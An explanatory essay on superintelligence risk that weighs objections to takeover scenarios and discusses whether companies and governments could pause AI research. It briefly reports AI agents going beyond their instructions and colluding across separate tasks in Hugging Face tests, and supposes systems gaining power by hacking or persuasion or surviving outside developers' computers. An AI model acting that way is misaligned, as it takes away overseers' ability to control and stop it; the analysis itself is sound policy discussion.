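In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever has it, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. He is less worried about a rogue system, but he thinks people who find a machine rebellion implausible are wrong to conclude that there is no threat to human survival. Even an obedient system could be hard to stop if its owner wanted to keep it running.

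### Sudden jumps, separate services and power

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned the first step of the chain in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that the classic writers tend to imagine one system that quickly goes from unimpressive to overwhelming in a world otherwise much like today's. If abilities rise more gradually, people fix faults after seeing weaker systems fail, and many other capable systems exist when the first very powerful one appears. He also doubted that self-improvement would produce a sudden jump, because AI research consists of many tasks that machines are likely to take over at different times.

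Much of this has held up. AI systems took over coding before they could choose good research directions, and weaker systems did misbehave first, as at Hugging Face. But in the growth models, even if automation is gradual, progress can speed up greatly once the last few tasks are automated. People also have to fix the faults they see, and a faster pace leaves them less time to do it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be a single system to stop. He expected very advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services, such as one that designs chips and another that tests software. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, including AI research, without any service having its own long-term plan for the world. People could switch off one service and keep the rest.

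Drexler's account shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't require an agent that improves itself. The industry has only partly developed as he described, because companies also sell general agents that can work for hours on many kinds of task. Separate services may also be less independent than they look if they are copies of the same model, since they would share its faults. OpenAI gave its agents separate tasks in the Hugging Face tests, but they still worked together.

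In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to inferring power from intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people became powerful mostly through technology, not because their brains improved. They see AI as another technology that people can use to increase their power, and think people can limit how much power an AI system gets. Brundage quotes a similar suggestion Bengio made in 2015, that if computers became as smart as people and had faster access to knowledge, people might have that access too.

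This is a good objection to inferring that a system would be hard to stop because it scores well on an intelligence test. A brilliant system with no internet access is easier to stop than a mediocre one that controls a bank's payments. But companies have strong reasons to give capable systems more access, because access makes them more useful. A system could also use hacking or persuasion to get power that nobody meant to give it. So the objection implies that the outcome depends on what people let AI systems do and how well they can enforce those limits.

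### Stopping the process

As long as AI systems run only on computers that people control, stopping AI research doesn't require defeating a superintelligence. AI companies showed in 2026 that they could stop at least parts of it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some of the training that prepares its models for release for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of that type until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

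The companies made these pauses voluntarily, after AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. The pauses show that a developer can stop the work when it wants to, but not that any company would stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

The faster AI research moves, the further a company falls behind its rivals by pausing. A one-month pause now puts it a month behind, but if its rivals were improving ten times as fast, the same pause would put it behind by ten months of progress at today's pace. An acceleration would give companies the strongest commercial reason to continue just when Chan and colleagues think people would most need extra time. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

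In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one proposal that a company can carry out alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

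Governments could remove some of the competitive pressure by making every company stop at once, but the American government has shown little interest in doing so. According to the Associated Press, President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might help contain an accident but doesn't limit research.

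*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using existing safe systems. Chan and colleagues suggest less drastic measures. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, develop ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement, and prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except the one it favours.

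Any of these measures requires governments to find the projects. Bostrom thought large projects would be easy to monitor and small secret ones hard to trace. Frontier AI research now depends on enormous data centres, so the most important projects are also the easiest to find. That may change as algorithms improve. If their efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years. A ban on large runs would probably slow those gains, since many of them came from training at large scale. Even so, governments might have to control smaller and smaller computers to keep the ban effective.

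Countries would also have a reason to cheat. One member of Grace's group pointed out that a country trying to build nuclear weapons in secret needs reactors and special materials, while a country that leaves a joint AI project may only need to steal some files. If a country believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might threaten or attack the rival's data centres. This would stop the research but risk starting a war.

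Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these measures before an intelligence explosion begins, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once one had started. The measures would also have to be ready before a system could survive outside its developer's computers, because an order to stop training would not shut down copies already running elsewhere.
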